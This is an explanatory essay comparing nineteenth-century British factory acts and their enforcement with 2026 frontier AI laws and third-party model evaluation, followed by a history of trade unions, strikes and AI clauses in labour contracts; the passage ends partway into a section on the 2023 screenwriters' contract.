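Parliament first limited working hours in cotton mills in 1802, thirty years before it reformed its own elections. Mill owners mostly ignored the law, and many ignored the next one too. In 1833 Parliament began to pay inspectors to go into mills and check. Owners then found a loophole in the hours limit, which Parliament largely closed in 1850. By 1878 similar rules covered most of British manufacturing.

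The table lists the main factory acts, with hours that exclude meal breaks.

| Act | Whom it covered | Limits it set | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in cotton and woollen mills | 12 hours a day, no night work | Visitors chosen by local magistrates |
| 1819 | Children in cotton mills | Minimum age 9; 12 hours a day under 16 | Local magistrates |
| 1833 | Under-18s in most textile mills | Minimum age 9, except in silk; 9 hours a day under 13 (phased in), 12 hours under 18 | Four government inspectors |
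| 1844 | Women added | Minimum age 8; 6½ hours a day under 13, 12 hours for women and ages 13–17 | Inspectors and sub-inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and ages 13–17 in textile mills | 10 hours a day, from 1848 | The same |
| 1850 | The same | 10½ hours a day, between fixed times | The same |
| 1867 (two acts) | Many other industries, and small workshops | Broadly similar to textiles | Inspectors for factories, local councils for workshops |
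| 1878 | Factories and workshops in general | Minimum age 10; about 56 to 60 hours a week for women | One national inspectorate |

Apart from the 1802 act, which covered some adult apprentices, none of these acts set hours for adult men. Yet many campaigners cared most about men's hours. Limiting children's hours could also shorten men's, because a spinner could not work without the children who joined his broken threads.

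### Why magistrates could not enforce the early acts

The 1802 act protected pauper apprentices, children whom parishes sent to work in mills. Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and father of the later prime minister, said he introduced it because his own factories were badly run and he had no time to fix them. Hardly anyone opposed it. Each area's magistrates, who were unpaid local gentlemen, had to choose two visitors from among themselves, one of them a clergyman. They could fine an owner £2 to £5.

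Some magistrates did visit mills, according to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1903). One reported sixteen apprentices in a bedroom that he thought fit for eight, but he seems not to have measured it. In some districts people did not know the act existed. Steam power then made the act obsolete. Early mills stood beside rivers in remote valleys, where owners had to bring in children from elsewhere. Steam mills could stand in towns, where children lived with their parents and worked for wages. The act's hours limit did not apply to these children.

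Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, drafted a much stronger law. It would have covered all the main textiles, set a minimum age of ten, limited everyone under 18 to ten and a half hours a day, and created paid, qualified inspectors. Owen had already cut hours at his own mill. He told a parliamentary committee that by the end of the year he expected his yarn to cost no more than before, because workers were more attentive and wasted less time. After long inquiries, Parliament passed a version in 1819 that covered only cotton, lowered the minimum age to nine, raised the daily limit to twelve hours, and left enforcement to the magistrates.

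Enforcement now depended on complaints. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only its workers could inform on it. The fine was by then £10 to £20, and the law offered the informer half, which was worth about ten to twenty weeks' wages at the average factory pay of 1820. But a worker who testified against an employer could not get another job in the district.

Many workers also had their own reasons to keep quiet. In seventy Lancashire mills that a royal commission examined in 1833, workers rather than owners employed about half of the under-18s. A spinner who earned by the piece could send out one of his three child helpers at a time and make the other two do the work of three. Each child then worked closer to the legal hours, and the spinner worked at least an hour longer than he otherwise could.

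Later amendments helped mill owners in some ways and restrained them in others. The time limit for bringing a complaint fell from three months under the 1819 law to two months in 1825 and three weeks in 1831. From 1825, an owner was not responsible for hiring an underage child if a parent had vouched for the child's age. But Parliament also barred mill owners and their fathers and sons from judging cases under the act, and extended the ban to their brothers in 1831.

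An owner who cared only about money would obey the law when

chance of conviction × fine > profit from breaking the law

Suppose an extra hour a day earned a mill £2 a week, or about £100 a year, and the owner had a one in ten chance each year of a £20 fine. The expected fine was £2 a year. Lord Ashley, the evangelical Tory who led the campaign in Parliament from 1833, wanted larger fines and imprisonment for owners on a third offense. In this example, the fine would have to reach £1,000 to cancel the gain. It made more sense to raise the chance of conviction, which required someone who could enter the mill without fear of losing a job there.

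### The inspectors of 1833

The idea of factory inspection came partly from manufacturers. Those who advised the royal commission of 1833 asked for local officials to police the mills. The commission thought this too expensive and proposed a few traveling inspectors instead. The commissioners remarked, a little cynically, that the owners who pressed hardest for inspection wanted to hold other mills to the hours they already kept themselves.

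The 1833 act created four inspectors, who could enter any working factory at will, question children, call witnesses, make binding rules and enforce school attendance. They could even try cases themselves, with the powers of a magistrate. They reported to the government twice a year and met as often to agree on a common approach. A breach carried a fine of £1 to £20, which the court could waive, and obstructing an inspector carried a fine of up to £10.

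Inspectors found it harder to prove a child's age than to enter a mill, because England had no civil register of births until 1837. The act relied on a doctor to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of the required age, so a tall eleven-year-old could pass for thirteen. In 1844 Parliament restricted certification to doctors appointed by the inspectors.

Four inspectors were too few to watch more than 3,000 mills, and their assistants had no general right to enter them. Enforcement also started late. *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (Nardinelli, 1980) dates it to after the factory census of 1835. The 1844 act gave assistants the right to enter, required owners to fence dangerous machinery, and took away the inspectors' powers to make rules and try cases.

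Campaigners for shorter hours hated the inspectors at first. They assumed the government would appoint friends of the owners, and the clergyman G. S. Bull said that these "factory inquisitors" would need only a torture room to complete their office. They changed their minds in 1836, when the government introduced a bill to let twelve-year-olds work full hours. Campaigners who had denounced the 1833 act rallied to defend it, including its inspectors. The bill passed its second reading by only two votes, and the government withdrew it.

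Once inspectors stopped trying cases themselves, they depended on local magistrates, who in mill towns often owned mills or knew men who did. Yet historians who have counted prosecutions find that inspectors won most of them, and Nardinelli (1985) set out to explain this success in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. The record is weaker evidence that the courts were fair than it seems, because inspectors chose which cases to bring and could avoid prosecuting an owner who had friends on the bench.

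### How relays defeated the ten-hour day

The 1833 act let mills employ children in two shifts, so that adults could keep working after the first shift left. Campaigners objected that this way of protecting children kept adults at work for up to sixteen hours a day.

The same weakness undermined the Ten Hours Act of 1847. The Act limited women and young people to ten hours of work a day, but owners could still schedule those hours anywhere between 5:30 in the morning and 8:30 at night. In the relay system, some owners sent workers out and called them back at different times. The mill could then run for twelve hours or more with its men at work throughout, while a woman paid for ten hours might spend fourteen in or near the mill.

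Relays also made compliance with the law almost impossible to check. An inspector who found a girl at her machine at eight in the evening could not tell whether she had started at six in the morning or at noon. To prove a breach, someone had to follow her through the whole day. Magistrates disagreed on whether relays were legal at all, and in February 1850 the Court of Exchequer decided that the wording of the acts did not forbid them.

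Parliament responded within months with the 1850 act, which allowed women and young people to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, or seven and seven in winter, with an hour and a half for meals and an early finish on Saturday. In exchange, owners got a 60-hour week instead of a 58-hour one. Parliament extended the same protection to children under 13 in 1853. An inspector who saw women at work at seven on a summer evening now needed no further evidence of a breach.

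Workers in Lancashire had understood this problem since 1832, when they asked Parliament to stop the engines at a fixed hour. Some owners agreed. A meeting of master spinners in Manchester told Parliament that no measure could be effective unless it restricted the power that drove the machines.

### Who wanted the acts

The movement was based in the short-time committees, groups of mill workers who organized for a ten-hour day. More than 12,000 people attended a county meeting in York in April 1832, many after walking through a day and a night of rain. In July 1833 at least 100,000 met on a moor near Bradford. Their best-known leader outside Parliament, Richard Oastler, was a Tory churchman who had compared Yorkshire's mill children to slaves. Other leaders were Chartists and Radicals. Tory landowners supplied votes, partly to retaliate against the manufacturers for campaigning against the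 Corn Laws.

Speeches for the Ten Hours Bill were mostly about children, but children were only part of the reason for supporting it. Tufnell, one of the commissioners of 1833, wrote that none of the bill's supporters who gave evidence to him backed it on grounds of humanity. That was probably unfair, since Tufnell belonged to a commission that workers had tried to boycott. But the workers said openly that shorter hours for children would shorten the adult working day, and that they hoped more men would find work. By 1841 a delegation from the Yorkshire committees was asking for "the gradual withdrawal of all females from the factories". Limits on other people's work could protect those people and also remove them as competitors.

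Large manufacturers had a similar mixture of motives. Charles Turner Thackrah, a Leeds doctor, described in 1831 how one busy employer had asked workers to return from dinner five minutes early. Other mills copied him, five minutes became ten, and soon no owner could restore the full hour without losing money. A humane owner in this position needs a law that binds everybody. So does an owner who already runs shorter hours and wants rivals to bear the same cost. In 1831 the larger manufacturers seem to have been responsible for a clause requiring any owner whose mill ran at night to prove that no underage workers were there.

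### Steam mills and water mills

Marvel (1977) argued in *Factory Regulation* that the 1833 act favored owners of large steam mills over owners of water mills. Rivers can run low in summer or flood in winter, so water mills had to stop on some days and make up the time on others. A daily limit on hours therefore hurt water mills more than steam mills. In 1835, children's share of the workforce was also 50 to 200 percent higher in water mills than in steam mills, according to the inspectors' reports that Nardinelli uses.

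When Parliament considered extending the limits to wool in 1831, woollen manufacturers objected that the limits would ruin the owners of water mills, whose hours were necessarily irregular. Marvel's account could hold even if steam owners sincerely cared about children. Owners who wanted to protect children and owners who wanted to hurt a competitor would have asked Parliament for the same law, so it is hard to tell them apart. Whatever their motives, the same rule burdened some mills more than others, and the owners with the newest machinery gained an advantage.

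### How much child labor did the law prevent?

Children under 13 made up 13.4 percent of factory workers in 1835 and 4.7 percent in 1838, according to figures by the historian S. J. Chapman that Tuttle reports in a survey of British child labor. Inspectors began to enforce the law between those dates, which suggests that it worked. But the share rose again, to 6.5 percent in 1856 and 10.4 percent in 1869, while the acts were still in force.

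Nardinelli doubts that the acts caused the long decline in child labor. In Tuttle's summary of his reasoning, the acts worked as a kind of tax on employing children, but fines were small and enforcement was loose, so breaking the law cost little compared with the wages or profit a child brought in. Technology was also reducing the need for children, since steam mills used fewer of them and self-acting spinning machines needed less help than the older mules. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, adds that children's share of the workforce had fallen significantly before any effective law. Early mills hired children largely because adults with no factory experience were unproductive there, and they relied on children less as a generation of experienced adults grew up.

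However, steam power cannot explain why children's share of mill workers fell to 4.7 percent in the three years after 1835. By Nardinelli's own estimate, children made up about 14 percent of workers in steam mills and 21 percent in water mills, so even if every water mill had switched to steam, the overall share would have fallen only to about 14 percent. In Manchester, where steam dominated, the share was 11 percent. The most likely cause of the fall is the law, though some of the missing children had probably just acquired certificates saying they were thirteen.

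Nardinelli has the better case on the longer decline. Figures by Charles Booth, also in Tuttle's survey, show that the share of textile workers under 15 fell from 15 percent in 1851 to 11 percent in 1881. In mining, where the law restricted children's work far less, the share fell from 13 percent to 6 percent. Owners' adaptation to the rules could also explain the rise in the 1850s and 1860s. The 1844 act lowered the minimum age to eight and limited children to half days, so an owner could employ one child in the morning and another in the afternoon. After that, the acts did more to shorten children's hours than to keep children out of mills.

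In *Child Labor and the Industrial Revolution* (1990), Nardinelli went further and treated child labor as a sensible response by families to their circumstances. In *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution*, Humphries (2000) asked how realistically a model of individual choice can explain the decisions that sent young children into such workplaces. Her objection matters for whether Parliament was right to intervene, but it does not change the estimates of what the intervention achieved.

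### AI laws in December 2026

Three American states and the European Union now have laws on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strongest failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did became law. The 1819 act had a similar history, though it required less than the best mills already did.

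| Law | Takes effect | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosures, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | In stages since 2025 | Technical documents and, for the most capable models, access to the model on request |

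The state dates and deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Officials in California and New York mostly read what AI companies publish or report. Unlike the inspectors of 1833, they have no general right to walk in and examine a model. California does protect employees who report dangers, which addresses the problem of the mill worker who lost his job for informing. Illinois comes closer to inspection by requiring an outside party to examine each large developer every year from 2028. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, supported all three state laws and describes them as transparency legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026).

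Fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. California also caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Office can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and ask for access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

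But the EU has delayed the part of its AI Act that matters most to workers. The Act classes many systems for hiring, promoting, monitoring and dismissing people as high-risk, and requires risk controls and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, the rules cover companies that train powerful models more fully than employers that use them to decide whom to fire.

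### Inspection by invitation

Some of the closest outside scrutiny of an AI developer so far happened without any law requiring it. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined data on computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

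METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On its main benchmark, scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

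Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which of them rested on redacted evidence.

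A committee of the House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the missing material, which the company declined to supply. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter of December 4, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. In 1834, a factory owner could not have refused an inspector who wanted to question the children in this way.

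METR's independence still had value, because it publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

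The private version of the August report also differed in tone from the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known this without METR, which had access to the private version. But METR could not require a correction, and Anthropic could have refused it access.

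### An aviation-style regulator, and who would benefit

In a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposes going well beyond the state laws. He argues that governments should treat frontier models like airplanes, with mandatory technical testing and audits, and should block or reverse the release of any model that does not meet high safety standards. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in a legislative framework covering four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

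The framework would require a large developer to hire an independent evaluator, who could read unredacted risk reports, test the most capable models and question staff. The evaluator would publish a review and say in it whether the company's redactions were appropriate. METR's November assessment would have carried more weight under this rule. Evaluators would still have to keep details such as a model's size, cost and design secret. Fines would rise with global revenue and with repeated violations.

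Anthropic's framework is more cautious about blocking models and offers several options for this power. Under one, a government agency could stop a company from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, but the agency might have to go to court first and might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. A regulator must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but under most versions of the framework, a company could release a model without prior approval, and the agency would act only if something was wrong.

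Critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Fear Itself*, Wilkins (2026) warns that companies can use safety as a moat to keep out rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) discusses a later essay by Amodei and says that Amodei wants only regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, and would have governments require the tests Anthropic already performs. This criticism closely resembles the commissioners' 1833 remark about mill owners.

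Karpf also objects to voluntary inspection. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the law puts them there. He thinks evaluators without that backing will be either outmatched or hoping for a job at the company, where salaries are far higher. He quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. The refusal to show a parliamentary committee the full METR report supports Karpf on this point.

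Anthropic's framework partly answers both complaints. Its duties apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up below those limits would have no new costs, and Anthropic would be subject to every rule. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. To keep evaluators independent, the framework suggests licensing them, paying them from a common fund, assigning them at random in high-stakes cases and making them wait before taking a job at a developer.

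The reply works better for small companies than for medium-sized ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. The same rules can also burden companies unequally for technical reasons, as happened with water mills. The framework would let an agency restrict access to a model already in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply in an afternoon, but one that has published its model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies. This could put developers of open models, many of them competitors of Anthropic, at a disadvantage.

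A better test of motive may be what a company wants in return. Several industry proposals would have federal law override, or preempt, state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal set out preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, risk thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. Anthropic's framework would allow preemption only after Congress had passed a strong law, and then only for the same narrow subjects. Congress has its own draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

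A large company's likely gain from a rule is a poor reason to reject it. Large manufacturers gained from the 1833 act, and without their support it might have had no inspectors. But when a large company stands to gain, it makes sense to have someone else set the thresholds and to check afterward whether smaller rivals are disappearing.

### Control of hours and control of companies

The factory acts reduced the owners' power over workers. Working hours were one of the main terms a mill owner could set, and from 1850 the law set them for women and young people. Men's hours tended to follow, because few mills could run without women and young people. Owners still fixed wages, dismissed whom they liked and decided what to build. But if Marvel is right, the acts also shifted some business toward the larger owners, which increased their share of the industry.

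The AI laws are narrower. Apart from the EU's delayed rules on hiring and management, they deal with accidents, misuse and catastrophe. They do not affect what a developer charges, which customers it refuses, how much compute it owns or what happens to people whose work its models take over. Even the power to block a release, which would be a real limit on a developer's freedom, would apply only to dangerous or inadequately tested models, so a company could pass every test in Anthropic's framework and still control most of the country's compute.

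## Trade unions and the strike

The factory acts shortened the working day but left wages to the owner. A weaver who wanted more pay could ask for it or quit, but an owner with other applicants could easily refuse the request or fill the job. Trade unions organized workers to ask together and, if the owner refused, to stop work together. The law treated much of this as a crime for part of the nineteenth century. Britain did not firmly protect strikes until 1906, and the United States did not do so until 1935.

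### How a strike works

Suppose a mill employs 100 weavers. Each produces cloth worth 100 a day after the cost of materials and earns 40. If one weaver walks out, the owner loses 60 a day until someone else takes the loom, perhaps the next morning, while the weaver loses their whole income. If all 100 walk out, the owner loses 6,000 a day, and finding 100 trained weavers may take months.

Each side's leverage is the loss it can impose by refusing to cooperate. Suppose the weavers want a raise of 5 a day. This would cost the owner 500 a day, or 125,000 over a year of 250 working days. A strike would cost the owner that much in about 21 days. Each weaver would lose 840 in wages over the same period, and the raise would take 168 working days to make up that loss. Since a strike hurts both sides, they usually settle first, on terms that depend on what each expects a strike to cost. Negotiating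 pay and conditions as a group, with the threat of a strike, is called collective bargaining.

The outcome of a strike also depends on how long each side can hold out. Unions collected dues to pay strikers, while owners built up stocks or agreed to support each other. Unions also had to discourage workers from breaking the strike, because a weaver who worked through it was paid the whole time and still received any raise the strike won. They therefore posted pickets at the gate and tried to make employers hire only members. Many of the legal disputes of the next hundred years were about these methods.

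### What a replacement does to wages

An employer who can replace strikers has less to fear from them. Suppose a less skilled replacement would yield the owner 30 a day after the replacement's own cost. The owner keeps 100 minus the wage from each weaver, and so gains nothing by paying a weaver more than 70. The general rule is

highest wage worth paying = worker's output − what the replacement yields after its cost

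If a weaver's work brings in 100 before wages and a replacement would yield the owner 30, the most the owner would pay the weaver is 70. If an AI system could do the same job and yield 90, that ceiling would drop to 10, and solidarity among workers would not raise it. At a wage of 40, the owner would make 60 from the weaver and 90 from the machine, so a strike would only hasten the change. The wage floor is what workers could earn elsewhere. If that is 25, the two sides can bargain anywhere between 25 and 70 in the first case, but no wage suits both of them in the second.

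These figures are for a machine that works alone. If a weaver using the machine produces 200 and the machine alone produces 90, the ceiling is the difference, 110, which is higher than before the machine existed. A union should therefore worry less about how good a machine is than about how much a worker still adds to its output.

A union can also bargain over the employer's use of the machine. If a contract requires the employer to pay 50 a day to any worker the machine displaces, the machine's yield falls from 90 to 40 and the ceiling rises to 60. If the contract bans the machine from that job, the employer's alternative is an idle workplace and the ceiling returns to 100. But if rivals who haven't signed the contract use the machine and cut the price of cloth by 60 percent, the weaver's output is worth only 40, and the employer who signed cannot afford to pay 60. Such clauses therefore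 work best when they bind a whole industry.

In the 1820s, Manchester cotton mill owners who were tired of spinners' strikes asked the engineer Richard Roberts to build a machine that could spin without skilled workers. Roberts patented the self-acting mule in 1825 and improved it in 1830. But mills still needed an experienced man to tend it and direct his helpers, and the spinners' unions were among the strongest in Britain at the end of the century.

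### Britain, 1799 to 1875

Parliament banned workers' combinations in 1799, during the war with revolutionary France, when ministers suspected organized workers of plotting revolution. Under the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, magistrates could jail a worker without a jury trial for up to three months for joining with others to seek higher pay or shorter hours. The 1800 act also forbade employers to combine, but they risked only a fine, and almost nobody prosecuted them. Many unions carried on in secret or as clubs that paid sickness and funeral benefits.

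The repeal of 1824 rested partly on a miscalculation. Francis Place, a London tailor and political organizer, and the radical MP Joseph Hume argued that the ban itself drove workers to combine, and that they would lose interest once they were free to do so. Parliament repealed the acts with hardly any debate, and a wave of strikes followed. Parliament tightened the law again in 1825. Workers could still combine over wages and hours, but "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone could bring three months in prison. A union could legally call a strike, but its members risked jail if they pressed others to join.

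Employers could also use the law of master and servant. A worker who left before the contract ended committed a crime, while an employer who broke the same contract faced only a claim for money. Between 1858 and 1875, employers in England and Wales brought roughly 10,000 such prosecutions a year.

Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, studied when employers used this law. When the price of iron, coal or cloth rises, employers want more labor and rivals offer better pay, so workers have more reason to leave. They used these price changes, which no single district could control, to compare places that specialized in these industries with places that did not. Prosecutions rose during booms, when workers could have gained most by moving. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalty in 1875, wages rose faster in counties that had seen more prosecutions, and they followed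 the demand for labor more closely. Naidu and Yuchtman also suggest that the law may have benefited workers, because a worker who could not easily leave could credibly promise to stay and might receive a lower but steadier wage in return.

The link between booms and prosecutions is less secure than the original results suggest. *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the published tables and then varied the methods. The results held in half of the checks, with test statistics on average 74 percent as large as in the original. They were sensitive to allowing for separate year-by-year changes in each region and to comparing master and servant cases with other prosecutions. That comparison matters because a boom might have filled the courts with cases of every kind. The law did send workers to prison for quitting, but there is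 only moderate evidence that employers used it mainly to hold down wages in good times.

The historian Christopher Frank describes how unions, Chartists and a few radical solicitors campaigned against these penalties for decades. In 1867 Parliament restricted imprisonment for breach of contract and gave many urban workers the vote, but judges ruled that same year that a union could not recover money from an official who had kept it, because unions restrained trade. The Liberals' Trade Union Act of 1871 protected union funds, but a companion act made most picketing a crime.

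Disraeli's Conservatives, who now also needed workers' votes, went further in 1875. One act permitted peaceful picketing and allowed strikers to do together anything one person could legally do alone. Another replaced prison with damages for workers who broke their contracts.

### The dockers and the railwaymen

Unskilled workers gained little from the right to strike, because almost anyone could replace them. Foremen at the London docks hired men by the day or even the hour from crowds at the gates. But in August 1889 the dockers struck to raise their pay from fivepence to sixpence an hour, and after about five weeks they won nearly everything they had asked for.

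The London dockers' skills gave them little leverage in their 1889 strike, but they won with the support of the stevedores, who loaded the ships, were much harder to replace, and stopped work too. Pickets turned replacements away, and supporters in Australia sent about £30,000 for strike pay. British union membership roughly doubled between 1888 and 1892, to about 1.5 million. After the strike, shipowners founded the Shipping Federation, which supplied strikebreakers to ports around the country, and the dockers' new union lost much of what it had gained.

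In 1900, workers on the Taff Vale Railway in South Wales went on strike, and the company sued their union. The House of Lords, acting as the country's highest court, ruled in 1901 that a union could be liable for the losses its strike had caused. The union paid £23,000 in damages, plus heavy legal costs. A strike works by imposing losses, so a union that has to repay them loses its leverage. In the earlier example, the weavers would have owed the owner 126,000 for their 21 days on strike.

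The judgment persuaded many unions to support what became the Labour Party, which won 29 seats in the 1906 election. That year the new Liberal government passed the Trade Disputes Act, which barred such lawsuits. Between 1871 and 1906, Parliament twice removed restrictions that judges had placed on unions, both times after workers gained votes or seats.

### The United States, 1842 to 1935

American courts at first often treated unions as criminal conspiracies. In *Commonwealth v. Hunt* in 1842, the highest court of Massachusetts ruled in favor of Boston bootmakers who had refused to work for anyone who employed nonmembers. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that workers could combine as long as neither their purpose nor their methods were unlawful. The decision bound only Massachusetts, and later judges held many union purposes and methods unlawful.

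From the 1880s, employers relied increasingly on the injunction, a judge's order to stop doing something. One judge could issue it within hours, sometimes after hearing only the employer, and could jail anyone who disobeyed it, without a jury trial. Even a temporary order could end a strike, because a delay of a few weeks could leave the strikers without money.

The Pullman strike of 1894 showed how forcefully the government could use an injunction against a strike. The Pullman company, which built railway sleeping cars near Chicago, cut wages by about a quarter but not the rents in its company town. The American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman cars, and traffic stopped across much of the country. The federal government obtained an injunction, partly under the antitrust law of 1890, and President Grover Cleveland sent troops. The union's president, Eugene Debs, served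 six months in jail, and the Supreme Court upheld the government's action in 1895.

American labor conflict was unusually violent. Ahmed White's *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism* reports roughly 60,000 strikes between 1880 and 1920, with more than 20 million participants and more than 1,000 deaths. Between 1917 and 1921, almost half the states made it a felony to advocate industrial change through sabotage or other crimes, or to belong to an organization that advocated it.

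Congress restricted federal injunctions in labor disputes in 1932. The Wagner Act of 1935 then made it illegal to fire workers for joining a union and required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers chose. A new agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), ran the union elections. Many employers ignored the act until the Supreme Court upheld it in April 1937. By then, workers at General Motors had occupied plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days and forced the company to recognize their union. The occupation also kept replacement workers away from the machines.

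The Supreme Court soon narrowed the protections the National Labor Relations Act seemed to give strikers. In 1938 it ruled that an employer could not fire workers for striking over pay but could hire permanent replacements for them. In 1939 it ruled that the act did not protect workers who occupied a plant.

White argues that the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's program of the 1930s, put unions on the path to their present collapse. In this account, workers got higher wages, benefits and freedom from prosecution in exchange for leaving control of the workplace to managers. The claim about the collapse is hard to test, since unions also shrank in countries with different laws. But the bargain White describes matters for AI because managers kept the right to decide which machines to buy, so American unions have had to win any say over technology one contract at a time.

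### What unions did to pay and inequality

The US Census Bureau did not ask about union membership in its main labor survey until 1973, when unions were already shrinking. For earlier years, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, used opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, that often recorded whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. They assembled more than 500 surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses, and reweighted them because the early pollsters had interviewed too many well-off people.

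Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than those of similar nonunion households throughout the period. The premium was larger for less educated and nonwhite families, who were especially likely to be in unions when membership peaked at mid-century. Unions therefore raised pay mainly in the lower half of the distribution. Some of the premium may reflect better workers getting union jobs.

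Farber and colleagues then estimated how much unions had changed inequality, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when every household has the same income, to 1, when one household has everything. In their household data, the coefficient fell by 0.053 between 1936 and 1968 and rose by 0.144 between 1968 and 2014. Union density, the share of workers in unions, rose by 12 percentage points in the first period and fell by 12 in the second.

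| How they estimated the effect | Share of the 1936–68 fall in inequality due to unions | Share of the 1968–2014 rise |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes of union households only | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |
| Comparing years for the whole country | 35% | 21% |

The household method leaves out any effect on nonunion workers, whose employers may have raised pay to keep unions away. The national comparison includes such effects but also captures anything else that changed along with union membership, and Farber and colleagues regard its results as an upper limit. Unions seem to account for about a fifth of the mid-century fall, which makes them an important cause, though other causes explain most of it.

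Two federal policies offered a better test of cause and effect. The Wagner Act increased union membership more in some states than in others. So did the government's promotion of unions at defense contractors during the Second World War, because some states received more defense contracts. In states where these policies increased membership more, a 10-point rise in union density cut the income share of the top tenth by 6.2 points and raised the labor share by 3.3 points.

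The Korean War helps test whether defense contracts might have reduced inequality without unions, for example by creating factory jobs. Contracts went largely to the same states, but this time the government did not require contractors to accept unions. Defense spending was unrelated to changes in either union density or inequality.

The estimates rest on 47 states and two unusual episodes, and Farber and colleagues urge extreme caution in applying them to other periods. If the same ratio had held after 1968, the 12-point fall in union density would have lowered the labor share by about 4 points, but this figure is at best a rough guide to scale.

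Part of the effect probably came from which companies the unions organized. Between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s, they won contracts at General Motors, Ford and U.S. Steel, three of the most powerful companies in the country. Farber and colleagues cite research identifying unions as the main restraint on executive pay in this period. Besides relieving hardship, unions kept the owners of the largest companies from setting pay alone.

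### Membership since the peak

British unions had about 4 million members in 1914 and more than 13 million in 1979. American membership peaked at 21 million in the late 1970s, according to White, and is now about 14 million in a much larger workforce. More than 30 percent of American workers outside farming belonged to unions in the 1940s and 1950s, compared with less than 10 percent now. Alan Bogg and Cynthia Estlund, in Verfassungsblog's *Democracy and Work* (2025), put private-sector membership at 6 percent in the United States and 12 percent in Britain.

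Strikes have fallen even further than union membership. White compares 1970, the high point of postwar strikes, with 2023, which journalists called the "Year of the Strike".

| United States | 1970 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | more than 5,700 | 470 |
| Workers on strike | about 4 million | 539,000 |
| Strikes with more than 1,000 workers | 381 | about 33 |

Bogg and Estlund link the decline to jobs moving from factories to offices and services, and to companies contracting out work they once did themselves. Employers' resistance and weak legal penalties for it also contributed.

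### Contracts that limit AI

The best-known contract on AI settled a 148-day strike in 2023 by the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. Under the contract, a studio may not treat AI output as a writer's work or require writers to use AI, and it must tell writers when material it gives them came from AI.

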